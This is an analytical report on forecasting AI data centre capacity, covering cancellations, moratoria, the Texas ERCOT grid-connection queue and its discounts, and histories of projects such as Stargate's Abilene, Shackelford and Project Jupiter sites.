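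The argument also applies only to near-term forecasts. SemiAnalysis places early proposals in 2028 or later, so losing them leaves its 2026 forecast unchanged. But the cancellations matter for a 2029 forecast, which depends heavily on proposals that were early in 2026.

### Moving to another site

The second half of the argument is that developers still build the planned capacity when a site is cancelled. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large developers that expect to lose a vote may, besides refiling in a friendlier county, change the design or choose former industrial land or land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals. The developers can do this because they hold a stock of unused sites.

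Heatmap adds that developers who pursue several sites at once still make money if only a few succeed. But nobody has published a count of how many cancelled projects reappeared elsewhere, or how much later they opened. Amazon says it has invested more than $63 billion in the county around Ashburn since 2011, so it has other places to build. But there is no public evidence that it moved those four buildings to one of them.

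A simple example shows why relocation matters. Suppose a developer wants two campuses and applies at five sites, each with an independent 60% chance of approval. There is a 1% chance that no site is approved and a 7.7% chance that exactly one is. On average, the developer builds 2 − (2 × 0.010) − 0.077 = 1.90 campuses.

| Chance of approval at each site | Campuses built, on average | Share of the capacity the developer wanted | Chance that a named site is built |
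|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.90 | 95% | 38% |
| 40% | 1.59 | 79% | 32% |

In the first row, about three of the five proposals are never built, and a tracker could record a cancellation rate of 62%, yet the developer builds nearly all the capacity it wanted. A forecast of total capacity should therefore start from what the developer intends to build and subtract a little, while a forecast for any one of the five sites should give it less than a 50% chance of being built. Adding up all five announcements and applying a 10% discount would overestimate both the total capacity and each site's chance.

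The model is too optimistic about the total because refusals aren't independent. Carbon Direct found that a denial in one jurisdiction consistently changes conditions for developers in neighbouring ones, and that opposition in all seven of its case studies led to wider legislative or regulatory activity. If many counties start refusing at once, a developer's other sites fail together. A developer that has to start again at a new site also loses time, and BloombergNEF's figure of three years of preparation for hyperscalers is a sensible upper estimate of that delay. A developer with a second site already well advanced would lose much less.

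So far, new announcements have far exceeded cancellations. Heatmap's 4.7 GW of cancellations for 2025 is less than 5% of the 101 GW that American developers added to BloombergNEF's list between its two most recent forecasts. Much of that 101 GW is speculative, but only a very large discount would make the cancellations important for total capacity. For the largest cluster, a forecaster should look directly at the handful of leading campuses. Most are already under construction, and opposition seldom stops a project at that stage, but if one did lose its site, capacity elsewhere wouldn't make up for the loss.

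### Moratoria by capacity

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria (temporary bans on new permits or construction) in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. These counts reflect politicians' attitudes to data centres. To estimate the effect on capacity, a forecaster has to list the projects in each area, remove those that already have permits, and assume the rest are delayed by the length of the ban.

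Many moratoria have almost no effect. Maine's legislature passed a ban until October 2027 on new data centres above 20 MW, Tom's Hardware reports, but the governor vetoed it in April. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 MW planned in the whole state, so the ban wouldn't have stopped any planned project even if it had become law. Four Indiana counties that adopted moratoria had no data centres, and SemiAnalysis's model listed no projects there beyond the early stage.

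Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded in June that moratoria fall overwhelmingly on places that don't matter, or on projects too early to affect 2026. The claim about places now looks weaker. New York's legislature had just passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, according to Rogelberg, and by October Heatmap listed state moratoria in both New York and Texas. The Texas pause concerns grid approvals, and the state has several large campuses, including Abilene.

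Heatmap's $260 billion excludes some of the projects stalled in those two states. That is right for a count of cancellations, because the developer may still be there when the pause ends. In a forecast, a one-year pause should delay the opening of unpermitted projects by about a year but leave their capacity in the total, unless the state extends the pause or developers start to withdraw.

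## Requests for grid connection

The Texas pause on grid approvals held up projects that had made a large-load request, an application to connect a big electricity user, such as a data centre, to a utility or grid operator's network. By August 2026, these requests totalled more than 474 GW in the state, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The record demand on the state's main grid is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". It is hard to estimate how much will come, but the grid operator, ERCOT, has some records of what happened to earlier requests.

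### What a request commits a developer to

Requesting a grid connection is cheap. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025, requires a developer to show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept that the grid operator may curtail its power. The minimum fee is about 0.0003% of the typical cost of a campus with 1 GW of IT power. The developer doesn't have to own the site, because ERCOT (2026) accepts an option agreement, which gives the developer the right to buy the land later.

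Developers make the expensive commitments later, after ERCOT has studied a group of requests together. Each developer then has to make financial commitments by a deadline, and ERCOT reserves grid capacity for it afterward, as Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections* explains. Under a standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November 2026, the customer would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand. Until a developer makes those commitments, it can withdraw and lose little more than the study fee and what it spent on the land.

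Filing in several places is therefore a cheap way to find out which site can get power first. In the earlier example, the developer wanted two campuses but applied at five sites, so the queues would show five campuses. Some applicants don't plan to build a data centre, since they can lease or sell land with a grid connection, or the prospect of one, to somebody who does.

ERCOT now asks developers to disclose any "substantially similar" requests, which should help it find duplicates. Outsiders will have a much harder time finding them. In late 2026 ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data centre projects for permission to publish their answers to a survey on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December only six had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

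### How much of the Texas queue is real

In April 2026, data centres accounted for over 87% of the queue, which stood at more than 410 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW was "phantom" demand. They compared the queue with the projects they track, but they don't explain what makes a project count as real.

It isn't clear how much real demand their estimate leaves. Subtracting the 311 GW of phantom demand from the whole queue leaves 99 GW. But they call it phantom *data centre* demand, and data centres had requested only about 357 GW, which would leave about 46 GW.

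ERCOT's own breakdown makes a large discount plausible. Later in the spring, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of requests for connection by 2033:

| Status | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Later planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

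The 321 GW of requests without studies is close to the 311 GW that SemiAnalysis calls phantom, but the two figures measure different things. A request may lack a study because it is speculative or because the developer filed it recently.

By September, ERCOT had sorted the requests for its first group study, Batch Zero. It conditionally put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in the top tier, "base load", and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, "studied load". It excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW), which can try again in a later batch. The 194 GW admitted is far more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of real demand, and nearly twice the "roughly 100+ GW" that ERCOT (2026) had expected in June. Either more projects were serious than expected or the entry test was too easy.

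(These tiers aren't shares of the 474 GW. They add up to 496.5 GW across 735 projects, whereas the 474 GW covered more than 1,800 requests, so the two counts must use different rules.)

Much less capacity is under construction. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by Life:Powered, a think-tank project that favours data centre growth, cites figures for Texas from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield: about 3.4 GW of data centres operating, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. Even together, the planned and unfinished projects total about half of ERCOT's top tier. Part of that gap exists because base load can include factories and sites that already have power.

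### ERCOT's discount

ERCOT has also tried to discount requests based on how earlier ones turned out. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) sets out the method for ERCOT's board. The method starts from the connections that utilities report, each supported by either a signed contract or an "officer letter", in which a utility executive attests that the demand is coming although the customer may not have signed anything. A 2023 law led ERCOT to accept these letters when planning new power lines, and by 2025 utilities were reporting 281 projects backed by letters and 132 backed by contracts.

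| Adjustment | Size | Past projects behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every new large load | 180 days | Large loads due in 2022–2024 were about 220 days late on average |
| Reduce data centres | To 49.8% of the request | Data centres due in 2022–2024 |
| Reduce officer-letter projects | To 55.4% | Officer-letter projects due in 2024, by the share of their load in service by February 2025 |

ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast* (2025) applies the reductions one after the other. If a developer had a contract for a 1,000 MW data centre due on 1 January 2028, ERCOT would expect 1,000 × 0.498 = 498 MW, starting on 29 June 2028. If the project had only an officer letter, ERCOT would expect 498 × 0.554 = 276 MW from the same date.

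The 49.8% probably comes from a small group of data centres that were already running. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) gives figures for energised data centres in February 2025, excluding those served by most municipal and cooperative utilities. ERCOT had approved them for 2,805 MW, and their highest draw was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% of that. (The slide gives the "highest utilization" as 50.20%, but that is the unused share.) Neither presentation identifies this group as the sample, but a match to the first decimal place is unlikely to be chance.

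If this is the sample, the 49.8% measures how much power data centres used after they opened. It isn't a delivery rate, because it leaves out projects abandoned before connecting. Using it as the only discount for contracted projects assumes that all of them get built. It could also make a forecast of capacity too low, because a data centre can have more equipment installed than its peak demand suggests, and some of these sites were probably still filling up. ERCOT was using a tiny sample, with 2.8 GW of approved demand, to adjust a forecast with 78 GW of data centre growth by 2030.

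The officer-letter ratio may be too low because many of the missing megawatts may only have been late. A project due in December 2024 had just two or three months to open before ERCOT took its count in February, and the average delay was 220 days. ERCOT had already allowed for delays by moving the date. Multiplying by both ratios may also count the same shortfall twice if some of the officer-letter projects were data centres that had opened and were using half their power. The 276 MW could therefore be too low for a project that is going ahead, although 498 MW is too high for a group of projects in which some will fail.

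ERCOT used different discounts for different purposes. Its fee revenue forecast needed to be cautious, so it assumed a full year's delay and counted only 20% of officer-letter projects' energy use. For planning power lines, where the risk was having too few, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counted contracted projects at 100% and removed the delay. A contracted 1,000 MW therefore counted as 1,000 MW in the transmission plan and as 498 MW in the adjusted forecast. Before reusing an official discount, it helps to check which error the forecaster was trying to avoid.

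### Replacing ratios with contracts

In April 2026, ERCOT's unadjusted forecast for peak demand in 2032 reached 368 GW, which few people in the industry found credible. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to reduce it. One was to apply a new "realization rate", the success rate of computing projects that had been due to connect by 1 March 2026. This is close to what a forecaster needs, because it tracks a defined group of projects past their due dates, but the public notice doesn't give the rate. ERCOT recommended the other method, counting only Batch Zero's base load, and the commission chose it in June.

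This replaces a percentage with an entry test. Depending on how a project qualifies, the developer may have to declare that it has ordered equipment with long waiting times, obtained site approvals, hired a building contractor and confirmed who will use the power. It may also have to post financial security. These are much the same signs of progress that SemiAnalysis looks for, and they are more informative about a single project than an average is. But the test doesn't give a probability, and a forecast that counts base load in full assumes that all of it will arrive.

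Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of northern Virginia's data centres, also sorts projects by contract. Its customers first authorise engineering work on a substation, then authorise construction, and finally sign an agreement to buy electricity. A customer that drops out after authorising the work must reimburse Dominion's costs. Dominion reported about 40 GW of data centre capacity across the three stages at the end of 2024 and about 47 GW in September 2025. That is a tenth of the Texas total, but the customer for every project has at least agreed to pay for engineering. A discount based on the whole Texas queue would therefore be too large for Dominion's list, and adding the two totals would mix applications with contracts.

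### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the commission to audit data centres before letting them move through the connection process. ERCOT stopped classifying projects for Batch Zero and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. In September, it conditionally resumed the classification but not the approvals.

*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. The immediate effect was much smaller. ERCOT identified 17 projects that had finished every other step and were affected through the end of 2026. Their peak demand would reach 6.6 GW, but only over five years. Projects between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, and ERCOT asked for an exception so that larger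 projects due in early 2027 could stay in the stability study required before they switch on.

The audit also checks the declarations behind Batch Zero. Most developers only had to attest that they met the requirements, but ERCOT can now ask for purchase orders, signed contracts and bank statements. It will disqualify any project that fails the check or doesn't respond. The number of projects ERCOT removes from the top tier will be better evidence about speculation than the size of the queue.

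Abbott had also halted environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, and the state had begun issuing them again by 16 November. Some news reports in November mistook this for the end of the freeze on grid connections. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT was approving connections again. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December, and the commission was due to discuss them on 17 December.

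If approvals resumed that day, a data centre that had been ready on 3 August would have lost four and a half months. The delay could be longer, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. The delay affects a forecast of the largest cluster only if a leading campus still needs approval to get enough power for its next phase.

### What happens when requests cost more

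Rule changes offer another way to estimate how many requests are serious. If a new fee is small compared with the cost of a real data centre, the requests that disappear were probably not serious. Knuhtsen and colleagues say this happened in Texas, where speculative filings "started to slow down" after Senate Bill 6.

The totals support this only briefly. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives figures from before and after the law, and White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) gives one from the month it passed. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reports the jump in spring 2026.

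| Date | Requests in Texas | Change since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | – | Latitude Media |
| 2 June 2025 | 156 GW | +93 GW | White & Case |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | +70 GW | Latitude Media |
| 2 April 2026 | 410 GW | +184 GW | RTO Insider |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | +64 GW | National Law Review |

The first three intervals are each about five months long. Growth slowed a little after the law passed and then more than doubled. By August 2026 the queue was three times as large as in June 2025. Texas also kept pace with the rest of the country. Knuhtsen and colleagues put all large-load requests in the United States at over half a terawatt in December 2025 and over a terawatt six months later. The Texas queue roughly doubled over the same period.

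The law may have had an effect even though the queue grew. The commission was still working out the law's terms more than a year later, so developers had a reason to file before the rules became stricter. The April jump came from a batch of requests that one utility, Oncor, submitted, and may partly reflect when Oncor filed them. The total also rises despite withdrawals whenever new requests exceed them. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) says that cancellations slightly reduced the queue in February and early March, just before the jump.

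AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, provides a cleaner test because it had stopped accepting new data centre requests in central Ohio in 2023, so new applications were less likely to offset withdrawals. In July 2025 state regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centres above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they contract for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio then reported that requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

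A minimum payment deters exaggeration far better than a study fee. A customer that contracted for 1,000 MW and drew only 498 MW, the amount expected from ERCOT's ratio, would still pay for 850 MW every month. Some of Ohio's missing 17 GW may therefore come from developers that still plan to build there but asked for less power.

A withdrawn request shows only that the developer no longer wants that connection on those terms. The developer may have moved to another site, filed again for a smaller amount, or decided to generate its own power, so the 57% is not a cancellation rate for data centres. Not all of the remaining 13 GW will be built either, since a developer can accept a minimum payment and still lose its tenant or its permit.

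### The record for power plants

Power plants also have to apply for grid connections, and records of their applications go back much further. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks them in *Queued Up*. The 2024 edition reports that 19% of the American projects that applied between 2000 and 2018, and 14% of the capacity, were operating by the end of 2023. Developers had withdrawn most of the rest. The next edition reports that 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

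Unlike most of the figures for data centres, these are delivery rates, because even the youngest projects had about five years to open and the failed ones are included. The rate is lower by capacity than by number of projects, so larger projects tended to be completed less often, which is a reason for caution when counting planned gigawatt campuses.

Applying 14% to the 474 GW in Texas gives 66 GW, almost exactly the size of ERCOT's top tier. The match is a coincidence, because the top tier consists of projects that passed a readiness test, some of which may already have power, while the 14% is the share of proposed power plants that were eventually built.

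There are good reasons to expect that a larger share of data centres than of power plants will be built. The developer of a solar farm often learns from the grid study that it must pay for new lines or substations, which can wipe out its profit. A company building a gigawatt of computing can absorb a much larger bill, because the site is the smaller part of its costs. It can also leave the queue and still build by putting gas turbines on its own site, as was planned for one New Mexico campus.

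Other differences push the rate for data centres down. A wind farm needs a windy site, but a developer can request connections for the same data centre in several states, knowing that most of those requests will fail. Partial delivery is also common. The rate for power plants mainly measures whether a plant opens, but a data centre can open on time and draw half the power its owner requested. Multiplying 14% by ERCOT's 49.8% would give 7%, though nobody has shown that either number applies to the current queue.

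A comparable record for data centres doesn't exist yet. ERCOT's interim process for large loads, which preceded the current one, began only in 2022 (*Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A*, 2025). Requests from that year won't all have had five years to succeed or fail until the end of 2027, and most of the 474 GW arrived after 2024. Until then, forecasters can use the power-plant record as a reason to doubt a queue total, but not to calculate how much of it will be built.

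## Histories of individual projects

Nobody has yet followed a full cohort of large AI clusters from announcement to outcome. But for some projects there are enough dated statements, permits and images to compare what the developer promised with what it built.

### Stargate

OpenAI launched Stargate in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025) describes a plan for 10 GW of computing infrastructure, costing $500 billion over four years. In September 2025 the partners announced five more American sites. Axios's *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported that these would add 7 GW over three years, but Construction Dive gives nearly 7 GW as the total for the whole project, so adding Axios's figure to the capacity of the first campus,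 at Abilene in Texas, would count Abilene twice.

The partners also said they were ahead of schedule to reach the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* makes clear that they meant funding and commitments. They hadn't published dates for powering up the individual sites, so most of the plan had no dates to check delivery against.

In April 2026, Epoch AI counted seven American Stargate sites with just over 9 GW planned and 0.3 GW running. If the last buildings at Abilene opened in November as estimated, Stargate had about 1.2 GW running in the United States after 22 of its 48 months, or 12% of its 10 GW goal. The project isn't necessarily late, since Epoch expects five of the other six sites to finish in the last quarter of 2028, but that schedule leaves almost no time for delays before the 48 months end.

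The 9 GW figure is also facility power. Epoch lists four of the sites at a combined 6.6 GW of facility power and, in separate entries, about 4.8 GW of IT power. Whether Stargate reaches "10 GW" could depend on which measure the partners choose.

### Abilene

heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gave the original promise for Abilene as 1.2 GW, complete in 2026. The developer, Crusoe, started putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operational. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, from a company that sells data on these projects, calls this the fastest build it has measured.

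The delivery record depends on what Crusoe meant. Epoch AI thinks that only the first building was fully running in September 2025 and that the second followed on 24 December. The first building took about 16 months from land clearing, and the second took about 19.

Later buildings fell behind. Permits had the third and fourth finishing in March 2026. Epoch estimates that they were running by 23 May, but Cleanview, citing Crusoe, says they still weren't online in June. In March, the remaining six buildings were all due by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Only four of those six had reached the customer by 10 September, and Epoch's date for the last two is an estimate. If that estimate is right, Crusoe missed its mid-year target by four months but still kept the older promise to finish in 2026. (Epoch's own forecast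 of a gigawatt by July failed too.)

Neither source gives a specific cause for the late buildings. Cleanview reports that the buildings already running went offline for days during their first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

### The expansion that changed tenants

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the expansion, and other outlets soon shortened this to "canceled". Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" three days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle said that two buildings were running, the rest of the campus was on track, and the company had completed leases for another 4.5 GW.

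Oracle defended the campus under construction but did not address the expansion, which Bloomberg was right about. One of Bloomberg's reporters then clarified that the companies had dropped the expansion lease but that their wider 4.5 GW agreement was still in place.

OpenAI and Oracle probably dropped the expansion for several reasons. Financing talks had dragged on, and the winter outage had hurt relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, so OpenAI risked filling the new buildings with older ones. OpenAI said only that it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

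Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. News reports put the dropped lease at 600 MW. Both figures may describe the same project, with 600 MW covering only IT power and 900 MW covering the whole facility, though no source confirms this. At the ratio Epoch uses for Abilene's existing buildings, 600 MW of IT power corresponds to about 860 MW of facility power.

The change of tenant makes little difference to a forecast of total capacity if Microsoft builds on roughly the same schedule, but it removes more than 40% of the planned campus from a forecast of OpenAI's largest cluster.

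### The other Stargate sites

Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* described the site in Shackelford County, Texas, as a 1.4 GW campus with completion expected in 2026. But the developer, Vantage, had promised only to finish the first of ten buildings and hand it over to the tenant by late 2026. A state filing now lists 15 February 2027 as the end of construction for that building, about two months later than promised. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) allows another six months for installing and testing equipment, so the first 140 MW of IT power would run from August 2027 and the whole campus from November 2028.

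Power nearly became a second problem at Shackelford. The on-site gas plant's first permit covered 709 MW, enough for three of the ten buildings at roughly 200 MW of facility power each, but Vantage was building all ten at once. The other seven depended on a larger permit that the state expected to issue on 15 December 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Despite halting environmental permits for data centres in the autumn, the state issued the larger permit early, in November, for 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

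The Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, is a 1.2 GW "fast-build" site owned by a SoftBank subsidiary. According to regulatory filings, its first building was due to be ready by October 2026. OpenAI had said that Milam and a site at Lordstown, Ohio, could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) forecasts that Milam will be finished at the end of 2028.

Epoch based its forecast for Milam on earlier sites, which took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to a gigawatt. That pace would put completion at about January 2028. Epoch then added a year because delays are more common than early openings and the median rests on unproven data. That extra year is a judgement, and it is large relative to the original estimate.

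Lordstown now differs most from how it was first described. Construction Owners' *Stargate Adds Five New U.S. Data Center Sites* said in 2025 that it would start operating in 2026. By April 2026, Epoch could see some cleared land but no large-scale data centre construction. The site is mainly a server factory, and Epoch now expects at most 0.3 GW there, with no completion date. The town has also banned future data centres.

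The sites in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan, were still at the foundation stage in April. Epoch puts them at 1.3 and 1.4 GW, respectively, and expects both to be finished in late 2028. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* listed Port Washington at about 1 GW, which may be the same plan measured in IT power.

In December 2025 Oracle delayed several OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED, which doesn't name the sites. MEED also reports that the partners halted planned data centres in Britain and Norway. Introl, an infrastructure contractor, dates the Norwegian announcement to 31 July 2025, less than a year before the halt. Introl also describes Stargate UAE as a 1 GW cluster opening in 2026, but as at Shackelford, that date is probably for the first phase, which is 200 MW.

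### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County has the best-documented delay among the Stargate sites. The delay is unusual because the power supply is behind the buildings, which are nearly ready. The project began in February 2025 with an agreement between New Mexico and the developer BorderPlex. That September, the county approved $165 billion in bonds, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). The public schedule was for construction to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026.

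Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) puts the finished campus at 1,750 MW of IT power and a capital cost of about $66 billion. The bond approval is 2.5 times that cost, so it would be a poor guide to the project's size.

The campus was to generate all its own electricity from gas, so it needed an air permit and a pipeline. In November 2025 the developers applied for two separate gas plants, each designed to stay just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for much stricter rules. State officials thought the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that after receiving about 7,155 comments, the officials ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. The application did not specify which turbines the developers would buy.

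On 27 April, Oracle replaced the turbines in its design for Project Jupiter with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy (Oracle, 2026). The change restarted the permit review. The state's supreme court paused the process for almost a month from August, and a hearing planned for September was moved to 7 December. In October Oracle changed the design again, and this looks likely to be the fourth application in 11 months, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

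The developers and the state have since asked to cancel the December hearing. The state can't say how long its review will take, so a decision is likely to fall to governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data centre projects on her first day, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

The pipeline is about 18 miles long and would cost $60 million, about a thousandth of the cost of the campus. A contract from September 2025 called for it to be in service by 15 August 2026. The pipeline company asked the federal regulator, FERC, for fast approval in January, but in March the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, FERC's staff objected that the application lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. That office received the request for a review the day after the objection, according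 to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026).

The company didn't fix the omission within the 30 days it was given, so FERC opened a full review in May. Federal land officials had meanwhile approved 16 miles of the route in 14 days instead of a year, according to KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026). The short stretch of state land still held up the line. The state refused it again in July, and the company moved the opening to February 2027, as KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reports.

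Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, and in August it said the project "remains on schedule". The original schedule had operations starting in 2026, so Oracle must have meant a revised one.

The June guidance now looks very unlikely too. In October, more than 4,000 workers were on the site and the buildings were close to completion, but nobody had started building the power plant. An Oracle executive estimated that the plant needs about 7,000 fuel cells. If the permit arrived in mid-2027 and the plant took a year to build, the first power would come in mid-2028. Oracle is negotiating backup power from the local utility, but the proposal covers emergencies, and the county says it would require changes to the bond agreement.

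Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated 2029 for first power after the fast route for the pipeline closed and the company told FERC that no alternative route existed. That date may be too pessimistic, because FERC's full review has moved faster than its name suggests. By October, FERC had produced an environmental assessment, which New Mexico's attorney general attacked as inadequate, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026). A successful challenge would make 2029 much more plausible.

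Epoch's estimate that the campus will be finished at the end of 2028 deserves less weight here. Epoch added a year to the date on a stormwater permit and did not model the air permit or the pipeline. Its usual method of tracking roofs and cooling equipment would fail at this site because finished buildings there could stand without power for a year or more.

### New Jersey and Denton

Smaller projects can be just as late, for more ordinary reasons. The developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It planned to finish the first 50 MW building in four months by assembling prefabricated parts.

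An executive said late deliveries delayed the project by two months. The shell went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September, the executive said the building was about to be delivered, but satellite images showed chillers being installed on the roof for only half of it. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 MW was energised around October and that the site still had only about 25 MW in mid-December, a quarter of what DataOne had promised for the end of the year. They estimate that the full 50 MW was energised in January or February 2026.

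The first 25 MW was about three months late, and the first 50 MW was four or five months late. But Knuhtsen and colleagues call 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry. An ordinary developer that promised a building in 18 months and delivered it in 18 would be on time but would have taken longer.

The remaining capacity faces a problem closer to New Mexico's. The developer has secured 400 MW of gas engines from a maker of ship engines, but local efforts to get an air permit have repeatedly failed, according to Cleanview. If the plant needs a permit for major polluters, getting one could take years.

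Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, was converting its sites to host AI chips for CoreWeave. In late 2024 it expected to start delivering capacity at Denton, Texas, and other sites by the middle of 2025. When it reported its next results, it announced a 70 MW expansion at Denton, acknowledged permit problems, and set a new target of 250 MW by the end of 2025. Six months later it also cited weather and construction as causes of delay.

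Chillers were missing at Denton in late October, which put the year-end target out of reach. The project fell behind schedule despite CoreWeave's commitment. The chips may have contributed to the delay, because changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems forced Core Scientific to redesign the infrastructure. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed, although Core Scientific didn't mention one in its explanations.

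### The first Colossus

xAI's first Colossus in Memphis went the other way. In May 2024 Elon Musk reportedly told investors that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be running by autumn 2025. Epoch AI dates its launch to August 2024, about a year early.

The existing warehouse explains only part of this speed. xAI also brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and because it was building for itself, it didn't have to negotiate a lease or agree a design with a tenant. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's clusters, has taken a similar approach to power at a new Texas campus, where it began installing 35 temporary turbines before it had the permit for them, according to Cleanview. Starting before a permit is granted can save a developer months, but if the regulator refuses the permit, the developer can be left with equipment it isn't allowed to run.

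### Two public supercomputers

Government machines are better documented, because public agencies announce the contract, speed and date, and usually have to explain any changes. Their speeds below are in 64-bit operations, so they can't be compared directly with H100-equivalents.

In April 2015 the US Department of Energy announced Aurora, a $200 million supercomputer that Intel would build at Argonne National Laboratory. It was to have a peak speed of 180 petaflops (1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) and enter service in 2018. In 2017 Intel abandoned the chip designed for it. The department then ordered a different machine, also called Aurora, with a speed of at least one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second), due in 2021.

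Intel's replacement chips were also late. Crews finished installing Aurora's 10,624 blades in June 2023. That November, about half of the machine reached 585 petaflops in the standard speed test, and in May 2024 most of it reached 1.012 exaflops. Argonne opened it for general research use in January 2025.

Aurora was more than six years late measured against its first planned date and at least three years late against its second, and it was over five times as fast as first promised. A tracker would leave out half the delay if it replaced the old entry with the new one, and would show the first design as cancelled in 2017 if it treated the two designs as separate projects.

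The plan for Britain's first exascale supercomputer failed for lack of money. In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the system, which was to be about 50 times as fast as the existing national supercomputer. Installation was due to begin in 2025. In August 2024 a newly elected government withdrew the £800 million for the project, saying that its predecessor had never funded it. The university had already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine.

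Ten months later, the same government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, so it would have been a mistake to count the project as permanently cancelled in late 2024. The new machine has no final performance figure yet, and anyone tracking the project shouldn't assume it will match the original target.

### Promise against delivery

The dates in the last two columns are a mixture of company statements and outside estimates, as described above.

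| Project | First dated promise | Revisions | Main causes | Latest documented state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.2 GW in 2026 | Mid-2026, then November 2026 | Not published for the late buildings | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; last two estimated for November |
| Abilene expansion | 2.1 GW in total, no firm date | Dropped by OpenAI in March 2026 | Power, financing, newer chips | Microsoft using the adjacent 900 MW site |
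| Shackelford | First building handed over in late 2026 | February 2027 | Not published | Under construction; first operation estimated for August 2027 |
| Lordstown | Live in 2026 | No new date | Not published | No large-scale data centre construction by April 2026 |
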